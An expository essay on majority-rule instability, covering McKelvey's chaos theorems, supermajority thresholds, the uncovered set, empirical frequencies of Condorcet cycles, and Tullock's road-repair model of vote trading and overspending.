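Without an unbeaten policy, a majority always wants some change, and the changes need not be small. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when voters have Euclidean preferences over at least two dimensions and there is no majority winner, a finite sequence of votes can lead from any policy to any other, with a majority preferring the new policy each time.

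The three-member library committee shows how this works:

| Vote | Policy adopted (books, staff) | Majority | Distance from member 1 | Distance from member 2 | Distance from member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (50, 45) | | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| 1 | (50, 36) | 1 and 2 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 24.0 |
| 2 | (32, 45) | 1 and 3 | 9.4 | 28.4 | 23.4 |
| 3 | (72, 65) | 2 and 3 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 22.6 |
| 4 | (72, 16) | 1 and 2 | 40.0 | 26.8 | 49.2 |
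| 5 | (3, 51) | 1 and 3 | 38.6 | 58.1 | 47.9 |

Each proposal is close to the existing policy's mirror image across the line between two members' favourites. An exact mirror image would leave both members as far from the policy as before. The chair chooses a point slightly closer to them, so both gain a little and vote for it, while the third member can lose a great deal. The swings in policy grow as the chair repeats this with different pairs. After five votes the committee spends 3 on books, although nobody wanted less than 40, and all three members are worse off than at the start.

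In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) obtained a similar result without assuming Euclidean preferences. He required only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, an agenda can generally lead to virtually any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

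These results are often called the chaos theorems. McKelvey proved that suitable sequences of proposals exist, but he did not show that anyone will propose them or how likely any outcome is, so the theorems don't predict that committees will wander aimlessly. To use such a sequence, a chair has to know the members' preferences, control every proposal and decide when voting stops, and the members have to vote sincerely at each step. For example, at (3, 51), any member who could still make a motion could propose (50, 45) and win unanimously.

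Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is also much easier to move policy towards the centre than away from it. Tullock had argued earlier that cycles would stay near the centre. Members may also look ahead. In *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, Rubinstein (1980) considered voters who refuse an immediate improvement because a further vote could leave them worse off than before. In the example, member 1 could have opposed (32, 45) for this reason, as the next vote led to (72, 65).

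### Requiring a larger majority

Another way to restore stability is to require more than a simple majority. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found how large it must be to guarantee an unbeaten policy. Suppose *n* voters choose from a closed, bounded and convex set of policies with *m* dimensions, and have convex and continuous preferences. A rule requiring *d* votes for any change guarantees an unbeaten policy for every such profile if and only if

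*d* > [*m*/(*m* + 1)]*n*.

In one dimension this means more than half, in two more than two-thirds, and in nine more than nine-tenths. The three people dividing £90 show why two-thirds is not enough in two dimensions. Two of them can always gain at the third's expense, so they would need unanimity.

For a finite number *T* of alternatives, Greenberg's bound, *d* > [(*T* − 1)/*T*]*n*, guarantees that at least one alternative is unbeaten. Suppose instead that every alternative lost to another that received at least *d* votes. Moving from each alternative to one that beats it would eventually produce a cycle of at most *T* contests. No voter with a transitive ranking can support the winner of every contest in the cycle, so each of the *n* voters must fail to support at least one. Each contest has at most *n* − *d* such voters, so there are at most *T*(*n* − *d*) in total. If *d* satisfies the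 bound, this total is less than *n*, so the cycle cannot exist.

Greenberg's result covers the worst possible preferences. Saari instead asked when a core can exist without depending on an exact coincidence, as Plott's balanced pairs do. Let *q* be the number of votes needed for a change and *k* the number of dimensions. Saari's 1997 theorem implies that, for rules short of unanimity, a voter's favourite can be in the core and survive all sufficiently small changes in preferences if and only if

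*k* ≤ 2*q* − *n*.

To see where this inequality comes from, suppose the policy is one member's favourite. In two dimensions, a line can be drawn through it and one other member's favourite. In *k* dimensions, a plane can be drawn through it and *k* − 1 other favourites. Tilting the plane slightly can put all *k* − 1 of those members on either side. If that side contained *q* members, they could all gain by moving the policy in that direction. Each side must therefore contain at most *q* − *k* of the remaining *n* − *k* members, so *n* − *k* ≤ 2(*q* − *k*), which gives Saari's inequality.

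For a simple majority with an odd number of voters, 2*q* − *n* is 1, so a core of this kind is robust only in one dimension. Larger majorities allow more dimensions. With 11 voters, the two results compare as follows:

| Votes required | Dimensions in which Greenberg guarantees an unbeaten policy | Dimensions in which a voter's favourite can be a robust core point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | up to 3 |
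| 8 | up to 2 | up to 5 |
| 9 | up to 4 | up to 7 |
| 10 | up to 9 | up to 9 |

With 8 votes and five dimensions, only some profiles have a stable core, so the last column does not mean that every profile has one.

Saari interprets 2*q* − *n* as roughly the number of supporters that opponents of a policy must win over to replace it. If persuading each one takes a separate issue, stability disappears once there are enough issues. His example is the election of popes. After disputed elections under simple majority, the Third Lateran Council of 1179 introduced a two-thirds rule, so a rival would have to win over about half of a pope's original supporters. But requiring a larger majority also makes it harder to replace a bad status quo.

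Caplin and Nalebuff showed that requiring a 64 per cent majority can be enough to ensure an unbeaten policy in any number of dimensions, if voters' preferences are suitably distributed. In their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), this policy is the mean voter's favourite, or with Euclidean preferences the average of all the voters' favourites. They make two main assumptions. First, a straight line (or a plane in higher dimensions) must separate the supporters of any two competing policies, as it does with Euclidean preferences. Second, the density of voters' favourites must be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Bell-shaped distributions and uniform distributions over regions without dents meet this condition, but an electorate with two separate clusters does not.

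The 64 per cent figure comes from a geometric property of these distributions. Under Euclidean preferences, a line separates the supporters of any challenger from the mean. With a log-concave density, the supporters' side can contain at most 1 − 1/*e* of the voters, or about 63.2 per cent. The three library members are too few and too scattered for this limit to apply. Two of them make up 67 per cent of the committee, enough to replace the mean policy.

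Stability can also return if voters reject changes that benefit them only slightly. Tovey assumed that voters support a new policy only if it improves on the old one by at least some fixed amount, however small. He also assumed that their favourite policies are drawn from a distribution with a centre, where any line that misses the centre has less than half of the distribution on the side away from the centre. Under these assumptions, the probability that simple majority voting has a stable policy approaches one as the number of voters grows. If the distribution is less centred, the minimum improvement must be larger.

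### One issue at a time

Real legislatures restrict which proposals can come to a vote. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, responded to McKelvey by considering votes on one dimension at a time. Under this rule, (50, 40) is stable in the library committee. Members 1 and 3 would still prefer (45, 45), but they cannot propose it because it changes books and staff together. Cutting books alone from 50 to 45 gets only member 1's vote, and raising staff alone from 40 to 45 gets only member 3's.

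Shepsle and the political scientist Barry Weingast later called such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium. It is stable because of the rules about who may propose what. A legislature can create one by giving different committees control over different subjects and forbidding amendments on other subjects. The simple median calculation also requires separable preferences, meaning that a member's preferred spending on books does not depend on the decision about staff. Black and Newing's complementary valuations violate this condition.

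The outcome also depends on how the legislature defines the issues. If the library committee votes first on total spending and then on the difference between books and staff, the medians are 100 and 0, so it adopts (50, 50) instead of (50, 40), although nobody's preferences have changed. Shi and colleagues found that voting on the sum and then on differences is often better for welfare than voting on the original issues, if voters' favourite positions have the same distribution on each issue.

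Separate votes can also produce a package that most voters dislike. Miller illustrates this with five voters and three proposals:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal X | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Proposal Y | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Proposal Z | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Each proposal passes by three to two. But voters 3, 4 and 5 each lose on two of the three, so if they care equally about all the proposals, they would rather reject the whole package. These voters are a majority, so the result is stable only as long as nobody can call a vote on the package.

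Losers have a reason to change such rules. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle 1980) lists ways to upset an equilibrium, including introducing new alternatives, changing the dimensions of the choice, changing the voting rule and moving the decision to another body. If members choose their procedures by majority vote, a disagreement about policy can become a disagreement about procedure. But changing procedures can take time and effort, so existing procedures can keep a policy stable even if a majority would prefer a different one.

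### The uncovered set

The uncovered set, which Miller introduced in 1980, narrows the plausible outcomes without relying on separate votes for each issue. Policy x covers policy y if x beats y and every policy that beats x also beats y. The uncovered set contains every policy that no other policy covers. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member.

In the library example, (50, 45) covers (3, 51). All three members prefer (50, 45) to (3, 51), so any two members who prefer some other policy to (50, 45) must also prefer that policy to (3, 51). The same reasoning excludes every policy that all the members like less than some alternative. But in the cycle between A, B and C, each alternative is uncovered, so excluding covered policies does not always leave a single outcome.

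Miller showed that if members vote strategically and know the agenda in advance, the usual sequence of pairwise votes on amendments leads to an uncovered alternative. This rules out many of the extreme outcomes that a chair could reach with sincere voters. In spatial models, the uncovered set also stays close to the centre. McKelvey proved in 1986 that with Euclidean preferences it lies within four yolk radii of the centre of the yolk, the smallest circle touching every line that has no more than half the voters on either side. In the library triangle, the yolk has its centre near (50, 46) and a radius of about 6, so the uncovered policies lie within about 25 of that point. This excludes the policy at (3, 51), which is 47 away.

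### Committee experiments

Even when a core exists, theory alone does not show that a committee will reach it. Fiorina and Shepsle give an example with four voters who all rank the same alternative third out of five. That alternative ties two to two with each of the others, so no majority will vote to leave it or to move to it. The other four alternatives form a cycle. If a change requires three votes, the committee ends up with the core alternative only if it starts there.

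Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested the core in the laboratory. Committees of five chose a point on a two-dimensional grid, and the experimenters paid each member an amount that depended on the point chosen. Members knew their own payoffs but could not reveal the amounts or pay each other for votes. They proposed changes to the current point, voted on them by simple majority and continued until a majority agreed to stop. The payoffs produced a core in some experiments but not in others.

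Fiorina and Plott compared the results with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The core consistently predicted best when it existed. When it did not, the outcomes were still more predictable than some theorists had suggested. Results also differed considerably between high and low payments, which led Fiorina and Plott to question how far experiments with unmotivated subjects apply to politics.

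A later experiment casts some doubt on how well the core predicts committee decisions. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) had committees make repeated decisions with two of Fiorina and Plott's preference configurations. Results moved away from the core over the course of the experiment, and the absence of a core again made no noticeable difference to stability. One possible reason is that members who meet repeatedly can return favours, which a model of a single decision leaves out.

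## How often majority cycles occur, and Tullock's case that they matter little

Theorists have proved that majority cycles can happen, and have estimated how often they do by calculation and simulation, and more recently from large collections of real ballots. Tullock accepted that majorities can cycle, but argued that this has little effect on what legislatures decide.

### Cycles among random rankings

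Three alternatives have six possible rankings, so three voters can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle requires one voter with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or one with each of their opposites, CBA, ACB and BAC. The voters can divide each set of three rankings among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations of ballots produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture, the probability of a cycle is 5.6 per cent.

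The probability rises with more voters and, much faster, with more alternatives. The percentages below, which follow from a table in Harrison-Trainor (2020), *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, give the chance that there is no Condorcet winner:

| Voters | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 7 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 23.9 |
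| 5 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 29.6 |
| 11 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 33.8 |
| Very many | 8.8 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 36.9 |

With ten alternatives and very many voters, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 49 per cent. When there are four or more alternatives, cycles are more common than the table suggests, because the alternatives that lose to a Condorcet winner can still form a cycle among themselves.

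The limit of 8.8 per cent may seem low. Three pairwise votes have eight possible combinations of results, two of which are cycles, so if the results were independent the probability would be 25 per cent. But they are not independent. Of the three rankings that place A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), two also place A above C. A's margins over B and C therefore tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate the two margins approximately follow a joint normal distribution, and the probability that both are positive is

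1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

Each of the three alternatives has this chance of being the Condorcet winner. Since there can be only one, the probability that a winner exists is three times as large, or 91.2 per cent.

### Other assumptions about voters

Under impartial culture no alternative is more popular than any other, so a large electorate divides almost equally over every pair. Among a million voters, a typical margin would be about 1,000 votes, or 0.1 per cent. Real electorates are rarely so balanced, and even a slight general preference for one alternative makes a cycle much less likely.

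The Mallows model describes such a preference. It starts from one reference ranking, and every other ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighbouring alternatives separate it from that one. Suppose the reference ranking is ABC and each swap reduces a ranking's probability by 10 per cent. A voter then prefers A to B with probability 52.6 per cent, and A to C with probability 54.4 per cent. Among 10,000 voters, even the smaller of these margins over 50 per cent is more than five times the typical random variation in A's share, so A almost certainly wins both contests. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that the probability that the favoured candidate is the Condorcet winner approaches one as the electorate grows.

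But a large electorate does not always prevent cycles. Suppose 20 per cent of the population hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the remaining 40 per cent divide equally among the other three. Then 53.3 per cent of the population prefer A to B, the same share prefer B to C, and the same share prefer C to A. The more voters we draw at random from this population, the more certain a cycle becomes.

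There is therefore no single theoretical frequency of cycles. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) examines 480 artificial elections generated from many models, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters. Only 264 had a Condorcet winner, and for several models the result depended strongly on the parameters.

Tullock made his first estimates with the economist Colin Campbell in "A Measure of the Importance of Cyclical Majorities" (1965). They used the Monte Carlo method, generating random votes by computer and counting how often they cycled. They turned to computers because they lacked enough data on real pairwise votes, according to Rowley's introduction to Tullock (2005), *The Economics of Politics*. The results of such a simulation depend on the distribution from which the computer draws the votes. In a later simulation, Campbell and Tullock found that the problem was less important in small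 committees that vote more or less continuously.

### Tullock's 1967 argument

In *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem*, Tullock (1967) argued that Arrow's theorem had little practical importance. He complained that this "phantom" had "stalked the classrooms and seminars of economics and political science". Even if majority cycles are common, he argued, they do little harm when all the alternatives in the cycle are nearly the same.

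The argument assumes many voters whose favourite policies are spread over a space of two or more dimensions. Of any two policies, each voter prefers the one closer to his or her favourite. According to Tovey, Tullock assumed that the favourites were spread evenly over a rectangle, though Tullock later remembered assuming a normal distribution. Both distributions are symmetric around a centre.

Tullock then argued that a policy far from the centre will lose to one closer to it. Each voter prefers the policy on their own side of the line halfway between the two. If the voters are spread symmetrically, the side that includes the centre has the majority, and the policy on that side is closer to the centre. With a finite number of voters the symmetry is not perfect, so Tullock allowed that cycles could occur in a small region around the centre, where the two sides are almost equal.

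Tullock's last premise is that rules of order exclude trivial amendments. Once the policy is close to the centre, only small amendments can defeat it. He expected most members to regard further proposals as "splitting hairs" and vote to adjourn. The committee would therefore stop near the centre, and the exact stopping point would matter little.

### Arrow's response and McKelvey's objection

Tullock recalls in *Problems of Voting* that Arrow sent him a generally approving letter but pointed out that the argument was not mathematically strict. In 1969 Arrow published a refinement of the argument, "Tullock and an Existence Theorem".

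Under perfect symmetry, the argument becomes exact. Suppose voters are distributed continuously, with some close to the centre in every direction, and every line through the centre has half of them on each side. The line halfway between two policies then always leaves a majority on the side of the policy closer to the centre, unless both are equally far away. Majority preference therefore ranks all policies by their distance from the centre, so the centre beats every other policy and there are no cycles.

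This does not establish Tullock's claim about real committees, whose members are finite in number and never perfectly balanced. Without that balance there is usually no majority winner, and McKelvey's theorem then implies that cycles generally extend over almost the whole policy space. Tullock was therefore wrong to think the cycles themselves would stay in a small central region.

A weaker version of his claim still holds, because majorities can move policy only a limited distance away from the centre at a time. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, credit Tullock with first conjecturing this result and explain it with the yolk, the circle described in the previous section. If the yolk has radius *r*, a winning proposal can be at most 2*r* further from the yolk's centre than the policy it replaces. In the three-member library committee, *r* is about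 6, so each vote can add at most about 12. The chair's five votes took the policy from about 1 to about 47 from the centre, adding between 8 and 11 each time. With a yolk of radius 0.5, the same move would take at least 46 votes.

Feld and colleagues also give reasons to expect a small yolk in a large group. In two dimensions, fewer than a quarter of the voters' favourites can lie inside it. If two new voters join and the line between their favourites passes through the yolk, the yolk does not grow. They conclude that the yolk will usually be small if voters' favourites are even roughly normally distributed. In that case there will often be a Condorcet winner among a small number of actual proposals, although every policy in the whole space can be beaten.

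Feld and Grofman, in *Stability induced by no quibbling*, made Tullock's premise about trivial amendments precise. Suppose every proposal must differ from the current policy by at least a distance *m*. A policy at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk can lose only to proposals within 2(*d* + *r*) of it. This is because, in any direction, a majority will move it at most twice the distance to the median line that crosses that direction at right angles, and every median line passes within *r* of the centre. Any policy with

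*d* < *m*/2 − *r*

is therefore safe from all permitted proposals. If the library committee had to change its budget by at least 20 at a time, policies within about 4 of the centre would be stable. One of these is (50, 45), the starting point in McKelvey's sequence. The first proposal in that sequence, (50, 36), would be out of order because it is only 9 away.

Tovey proved that in large electorates the minimum change can be as small as one likes if the distribution is centred, which he also assumed in his result on minimum improvements. He presented this as the first proof of Tullock's argument, which earlier work had neither proved nor disproved. But he doubted that real populations are perfectly centred. Data on the US Senate in 1985 showed two large opposing groups and a smaller one between them, which seemed roughly consistent with his assumption but not with a normal or uniform distribution.

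Tullock later gave up the argument for a different reason. *Problems of Voting* calls it logically compelling but "refuted by the real world", because legislatures do not approach the centre through a long series of small amendments. Their final votes are usually between very different options, such as giving or lending 17 billion dollars to the provisional Iraqi government. Tullock now thought legislatures, like kings, stop deliberating when further discussion no longer seems worth the time. The result would normally be well away from the centre, but not catastrophic.

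### Vote trading as an explanation of stability

Tullock had already offered another explanation in "Why So Much Stability" (1981). Majority voting appeared unstable in theory, but legislatures passed laws and kept them. Rowley writes in the introduction to Tullock (2004), *Virginia Political Economy*, that Tullock's answer was that the paradox does not arise when members trade votes or vote strategically, and that both happen in every representative assembly.

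Vote trading could stabilise decisions because a member who deserts a bargain for a slightly better offer may find it hard to make another bargain later. But no court enforces promises between legislators, and members left out of one bargain can try to break it up by offering another. Bargaining alone does not rule out cycles, so the observed stability may come from other sources, such as the restrictions Shepsle describes on who may propose what. These rules have the advantage that members don't have to renegotiate them for each bill.

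The stability of laws is also weak evidence about preferences. Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability*, distinguish preference cycles from voting cycles. The majority cycles described so far are preference cycles, which can exist even if the legislature votes twice, adopts one of three alternatives and never returns to the subject. A voting cycle occurs only if the legislature's votes move from one alternative to another and eventually back to the first. Tullock could observe that voting cycles were rare, but we can't infer from this how common preference cycles are.

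### What ranked ballots show

Ranked ballots provide a more direct test, because researchers can use them to compute the result of every pairwise contest, including those that never took place. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined nearly 2,000 elections and over 20,000 internet polls:

| Ballots | Contests | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
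| Scottish elections | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 | 26.4% |

Every Australian election in the data had a Condorcet winner. An election can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie at the top rather than a cycle, so these figures are upper limits on how often cycles prevented a winner. Ties are more likely when few people vote, and both ties and cycles become more likely as options are added. The high figure for internet polls is therefore weak evidence about elections with thousands of voters and a handful of candidates.

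*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found nearly the same result in another dataset of ranked-choice elections, where 419 of 421 had a Condorcet winner. In 228 of the 421, a majority ranked one candidate first, which makes a cycle at the top impossible. Two of the remaining 193 elections, or about 1 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. This is still far below the 8.8 per cent that impartial culture predicts for a large electorate with only three candidates.

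One of the two exceptions was a school board election in Oakland, California. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) identifies Oakland's 2022 race for District 4 School Director as one of the most paradoxical ranked-choice elections on record. The school board election also had no Condorcet loser (a candidate whom every other candidate beats), and neither does any three-way cycle.

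These elections do not test McKelvey's theorem directly, because the theorem concerns every policy that someone could propose and voters rank only the candidates who stand. Parties and a familiar left–right division may also make voters' rankings of candidates more alike than legislators' rankings of amendments.

Legislatures rarely record full rankings, so researchers have to infer them from votes, speeches and party positions. Harrison-Trainor lists several reported cycles, including one that Riker found among amendments to the US Agricultural Appropriation Act of 1953, and others in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. In a 2014 review of published studies, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections of various kinds, or 9.4 per cent. This figure probably overstates how common cycles are, because researchers are more likely to write about a vote that produced a cycle than about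 one that did not.

### Riker and Mackie

Riker believed that cycles were important even if they were not frequent. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that politicians on the losing side have a reason to create them by raising a new issue that divides the existing majority. If so, cycles will be most common on the questions that matter most, and an average over all elections will understate their importance. Riker also argued that reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, and that strategic voting and control of the agenda conceal those preferences. He concluded that election results do not reveal a popular will, and that voting is valuable mainly because it lets people remove their rulers.

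*The General Will and Social Choice Theory* (1992) calls this conclusion premature. Data from ranked-choice elections also weaken the claim that the choice of rule makes a large difference. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, almost always elected the Condorcet winner. Grofman expected most votes on policies in two or three dimensions to have fairly central and stable outcomes, even though cycles exist in theory.

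In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie went through Riker's historical cases and argued that the alleged cycles depended on mistaken or doubtful assumptions about what the participants wanted. He held that cycles are rare in politics and do little damage when they occur.

The Powell Amendment shows why such disputes are hard to settle. The House voted for the ban and then against the amended bill, but it did not vote between the plain bill and no aid, so to find a cycle Riker had to show that a majority preferred the plain bill. If Southern Democrats preferred it to no aid, as he assumed, there was a cycle. If they secretly preferred no aid, the two recorded votes could have been the same, but no aid would have beaten both bills and been the Condorcet winner.

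## Tullock's road-repair model: vote trading and overspending

In vote trading, or logrolling, voters support one another's measures. This can give those with a great deal at stake more influence. In his 1959 article, Tullock used a model of road repairs to explain why vote trading can also lead to overspending. Buchanan and Tullock revised the model for *The Calculus of Consent*.

### One hundred farmers and their roads

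A township has 100 farmers with similar farms. State highways run through it, but the farmers can reach them only by local roads, which the township maintains. Each local road serves four or five farmers. Any farmer may propose repairing a particular road, and all 100 then vote on the proposal. If a majority agrees, the township does the work and adjusts the property tax on all the farms to cover the cost.

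Suppose each farmer considers every repair separately. The five who live on a road would each pay about a hundredth of the cost for a better route to the highway. The other 95 would pay the same tax and get nothing, so they vote no. This happens with every road, so the township repairs none, although all 100 farmers would gain if it repaired them all.

Tullock thought that people would not trade votes in large referendums with secret ballots, because nobody can check whether the other side voted as promised and a single vote is worth too little to bargain over. In the township, as in a legislature, a fairly small number of people vote openly on one measure after another, so they can trade votes.

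### The Kantian standard and the maximisers

The farmers could also vote on principle. Each would choose one standard of repair for all the local roads, weighing the benefit of a road at that standard against the tax needed to keep every road at it. Each would then vote for any repair that standard called for, on any road. Tullock called these farmers Kantians, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If their standards differ, a repair passes whenever the standards of a majority call for it, so every road ends up at about the median standard, much as in Black's theorem.

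Buchanan and Tullock used this outcome as their benchmark, although they did not consider it fully efficient. Farmers who want better or worse roads than the median pay the same tax as everyone else. The outcome would be efficient if all the farmers wanted the same standard, or if their taxes varied with the standard each wanted.

A "maximiser" votes for every repair to his or her own road and against all others. The following numbers, which are an illustration and not Tullock's own, show why this pays. There are 20 roads with five farmers on each, and keeping a road at level 100 costs 100. The farmers' standards are 51, 52, 53 and so on up to 150. A repair needs 51 votes, so if all are Kantians, every road stays at 100. Now five neighbours with standards of 70, 80, 90, 110 and 130 become maximisers, followed by five on another road with standards of 71, 81, 91, 111 and 131:

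| | Maximisers' roads | Other roads | Tax per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All farmers are Kantians | none | 100 | 20.00 |
| One road of maximisers | 103 | 98 | 19.65 |
| Two roads of maximisers, no trading | 101 | 96 | 19.30 |
| Two roads of maximisers, trading votes | 106 | 96 | 19.40 |

The first five get a better road and a lower tax bill. The three with low standards now vote for repairs to their own road that they used to oppose, and the two with high standards vote against repairs to other roads that they used to support. When the voters on a second road do the same, each group votes against the other's repairs and both lose some of the advantage. By trading votes, they can raise both roads to 106 for another 0.10 each in tax. The remaining Kantians now pay almost as much as before for worse roads, which gives them a reason to switch too.

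### A coalition of 51

To see what happens when trading spreads, take a simpler illustration in which every farmer has a separate road and all the farmers are alike. Repairing a road to level *x* costs *x*, and the farmer who uses it values the repair at 20√*x*. The net gain, 20√*x* − *x*, is greatest when one more unit of repair is worth exactly what it costs:

10/√*x* = 1, so *x* = 100.

Spending 100 on a road's repair brings a benefit of 200. If the township spends 100 on every road, each farmer gains 100 after costs. Kantians would all vote for this.

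Suppose instead that 51 maximisers agree to repair one another's roads, all to the same level, and to vote against the rest. All 100 farmers pay for the work, so each member of the coalition pays only 51 per cent of the cost of one road. The members choose the level that maximises 20√*x* − 0.51*x*:

10/√*x* = 0.51, so *x* ≈ 384.

Each member pays 196 in tax for a benefit of 392, a net gain of 196. The 49 others also pay 196 each and get nothing. The township's average net gain is less than 4 per farmer, compared with 100 if it had repaired every road to the efficient level.

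This coalition is unstable, because the 49 outsiders need only two more votes. They could offer two of the members repairs to level 600 and keep their own 49 roads at 384. The two defectors would then gain about 290 each instead of 196, and the former outsiders would gain about 192 each instead of losing 196. But the 49 members left behind could make a similar offer to two members of the new majority. As with the three people dividing £90, any majority can be displaced by some other group, in this case another group of 51.

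### Overlapping bargains

Tullock expected each farmer to make separate agreements with the 50 others needed to get his or her own road repaired, and to vote for their roads in return. He did not expect one closed coalition to last. Farmer A might make a deal with farmers B to M and some others, while farmer M makes one with A and with farmers N to Z.

When deciding how much repair to ask for, a farmer counts the tax for the 51 roads in his or her own bargains. This is the same calculation as before, so it gives the same level of about 384. But because the bargains overlap, a majority now approves repairs on all 100 roads, and each farmer has to pay for 49 roads that he or she voted against.

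| | Level of own road | Benefit | Tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every road at the efficient level | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Coalition of 51: member | 384 | 392 | 196 | 196 |
| Coalition of 51: outsider | 0 | 0 | 196 | −196 |
| Overlapping bargains: every farmer | 384 | 392 | 384 | 8 |

Each farmer gains 196 from their own bargains but loses 188 from other farmers' bargains. A farmer who refused to trade would do much worse, paying about 381 towards the other 99 roads and getting no repairs. Every farmer therefore has a reason to keep trading, although all would prefer the efficient level of repairs.

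The size of the loss depends heavily on how quickly extra repairs lose their value. Suppose the benefit is 126.5 times the fourth root of *x* instead of 20 times the square root. The efficient level is still 100, but a farmer counting 51 per cent of the cost chooses only about 245. If every road is repaired to that level, the farmers keep 85 per cent of the greatest possible gain, compared with 8 per cent in the first version. Tullock's argument therefore shows that the farmers will spend too much, but not how much they will waste. Buchanan and Tullock also note that the extra taxes make farmers poorer, so they would want somewhat less repair.

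### Could the farmers restrain themselves?

Buchanan and Tullock considered two reasons why the farmers might not behave this way. The first was that farmers might think it wrong to trade votes or to oppose repairs that were needed by their own standard. Buchanan and Tullock replied that some society might have such a morality, but that American politics did not, because Americans called open logrolling bad but attached no real stigma to those who did it.

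The second was foresight. If each farmer realised that becoming a maximiser would lead everyone else to do the same, self-interest alone might keep them all Kantian. Buchanan and Tullock compared this to the idea that a trade union will not demand higher wages because other unions would follow and prices would rise. They also found a logical flaw in the farmers' reasoning. If one farmer did become a maximiser, the same reasoning would make each of the other 99 hold back for fear of being imitated, so the first farmer would have had nothing to fear.

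This reply shows that fear of imitation is not enough, but the farmers might have other ways to enforce a standard. They vote on roads year after year, so they could refuse to repair the road of anyone who broke the standard. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that a farmer might hold back as long as everyone else did. They thought this required more mutual trust than any real group was likely to have, since each farmer would also have to believe that all the others felt the same way. Their doubt is reasonable for 100 farmers, but less convincing for a small committee whose members have worked together for years.

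The farmers could also adopt a formula for deciding when a road needs repair, or leave the decision to an official. Buchanan and Tullock thought this could work for similar projects such as roads. They did not think anyone could write a formula to compare irrigation in the West, payments to Midwestern farmers for growing less, aid to Israel and dredging Baltimore's harbour. A legislature choosing among such different projects would have to bargain instead.

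### When trading helps an intense minority

Tullock did not think that vote trading was always harmful. It can stop measures like the one used earlier to show the limits of May's theorem, which brought two voters 10 each and cost a third 100. Here that measure is P, and the same three voters must also decide on Q:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure P | +10 | +10 | −100 | −80 |
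| Measure Q | +50 | −10 | −10 | +30 |

If the voters decide each measure separately, P passes and Q fails, both by two to one, for a total loss of 80. But voter 3 can offer to support Q if voter 1 opposes P. If voter 1 accepts, P fails and Q passes, so voter 1 gains 50 instead of 10 and voter 3 loses 10 instead of 100. Voter 2 is worse off by 20, but the group gains 30 in total instead of losing 80.

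The same kind of bargain can also do harm. Suppose each of three voters has a favourite project that brings that voter 30 and costs the other two 20 each. Every project leaves the group 10 worse off, and without trading, every project fails. Voters 1 and 2 can trade votes to pass their two projects. Each then gains 10 overall, while voter 3 loses 40 and so has a reason to make deals as well. If all three pairs trade and all three projects pass, each voter gains 30, loses 40 and ends up 10 worse off than with no projects. Traders can ignore losses to the voter they leave out, so their agreement does not show that the group gains.

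Buchanan and Tullock point out that trading changes the result only when the minority cares more than the majority. If the majority cares at least as much, it can match any offer the minority makes. Their example of a beneficial trade is one that defeats a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. The proposal might pass in a national referendum, where many voters would be only mildly in favour. It would fail in Congress, because the minority's representatives would promise their votes on other measures in exchange for votes against it.

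Vote trading can also bring about a general programme that a minority strongly wants. Suppose Easterners want water projects throughout the country, Westerners care only about projects in their own areas, and Southerners are indifferent. Bargains among the Westerners produce many of the projects the Easterners want. Similarly, if some farmers care intensely about good roads across the township and the others have only weak views, repairing every road to a standard above the median could be better than the Kantian outcome.

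### Downs's defence of majority voting

Anthony Downs, who had commented on a draft of the 1959 article, published a reply two years later. In *In Defense of Majority Voting* (1961), he argued that the waste came from Tullock's other assumptions and not from majority voting. Grandjean, in *Gordon Tullock on Majority Voting*, sets out the seven assumptions that Downs identified:

1. Everyone pays taxes, but spending can benefit particular people.
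2. Citizens vote directly on measures.
3. The township treats each road as a separate project and not as part of a programme.
4. Voters can bargain with each other.
5. A majority is enough to pass a measure.
6. Many measures come to a vote.
7. Voters decide on one measure at a time.

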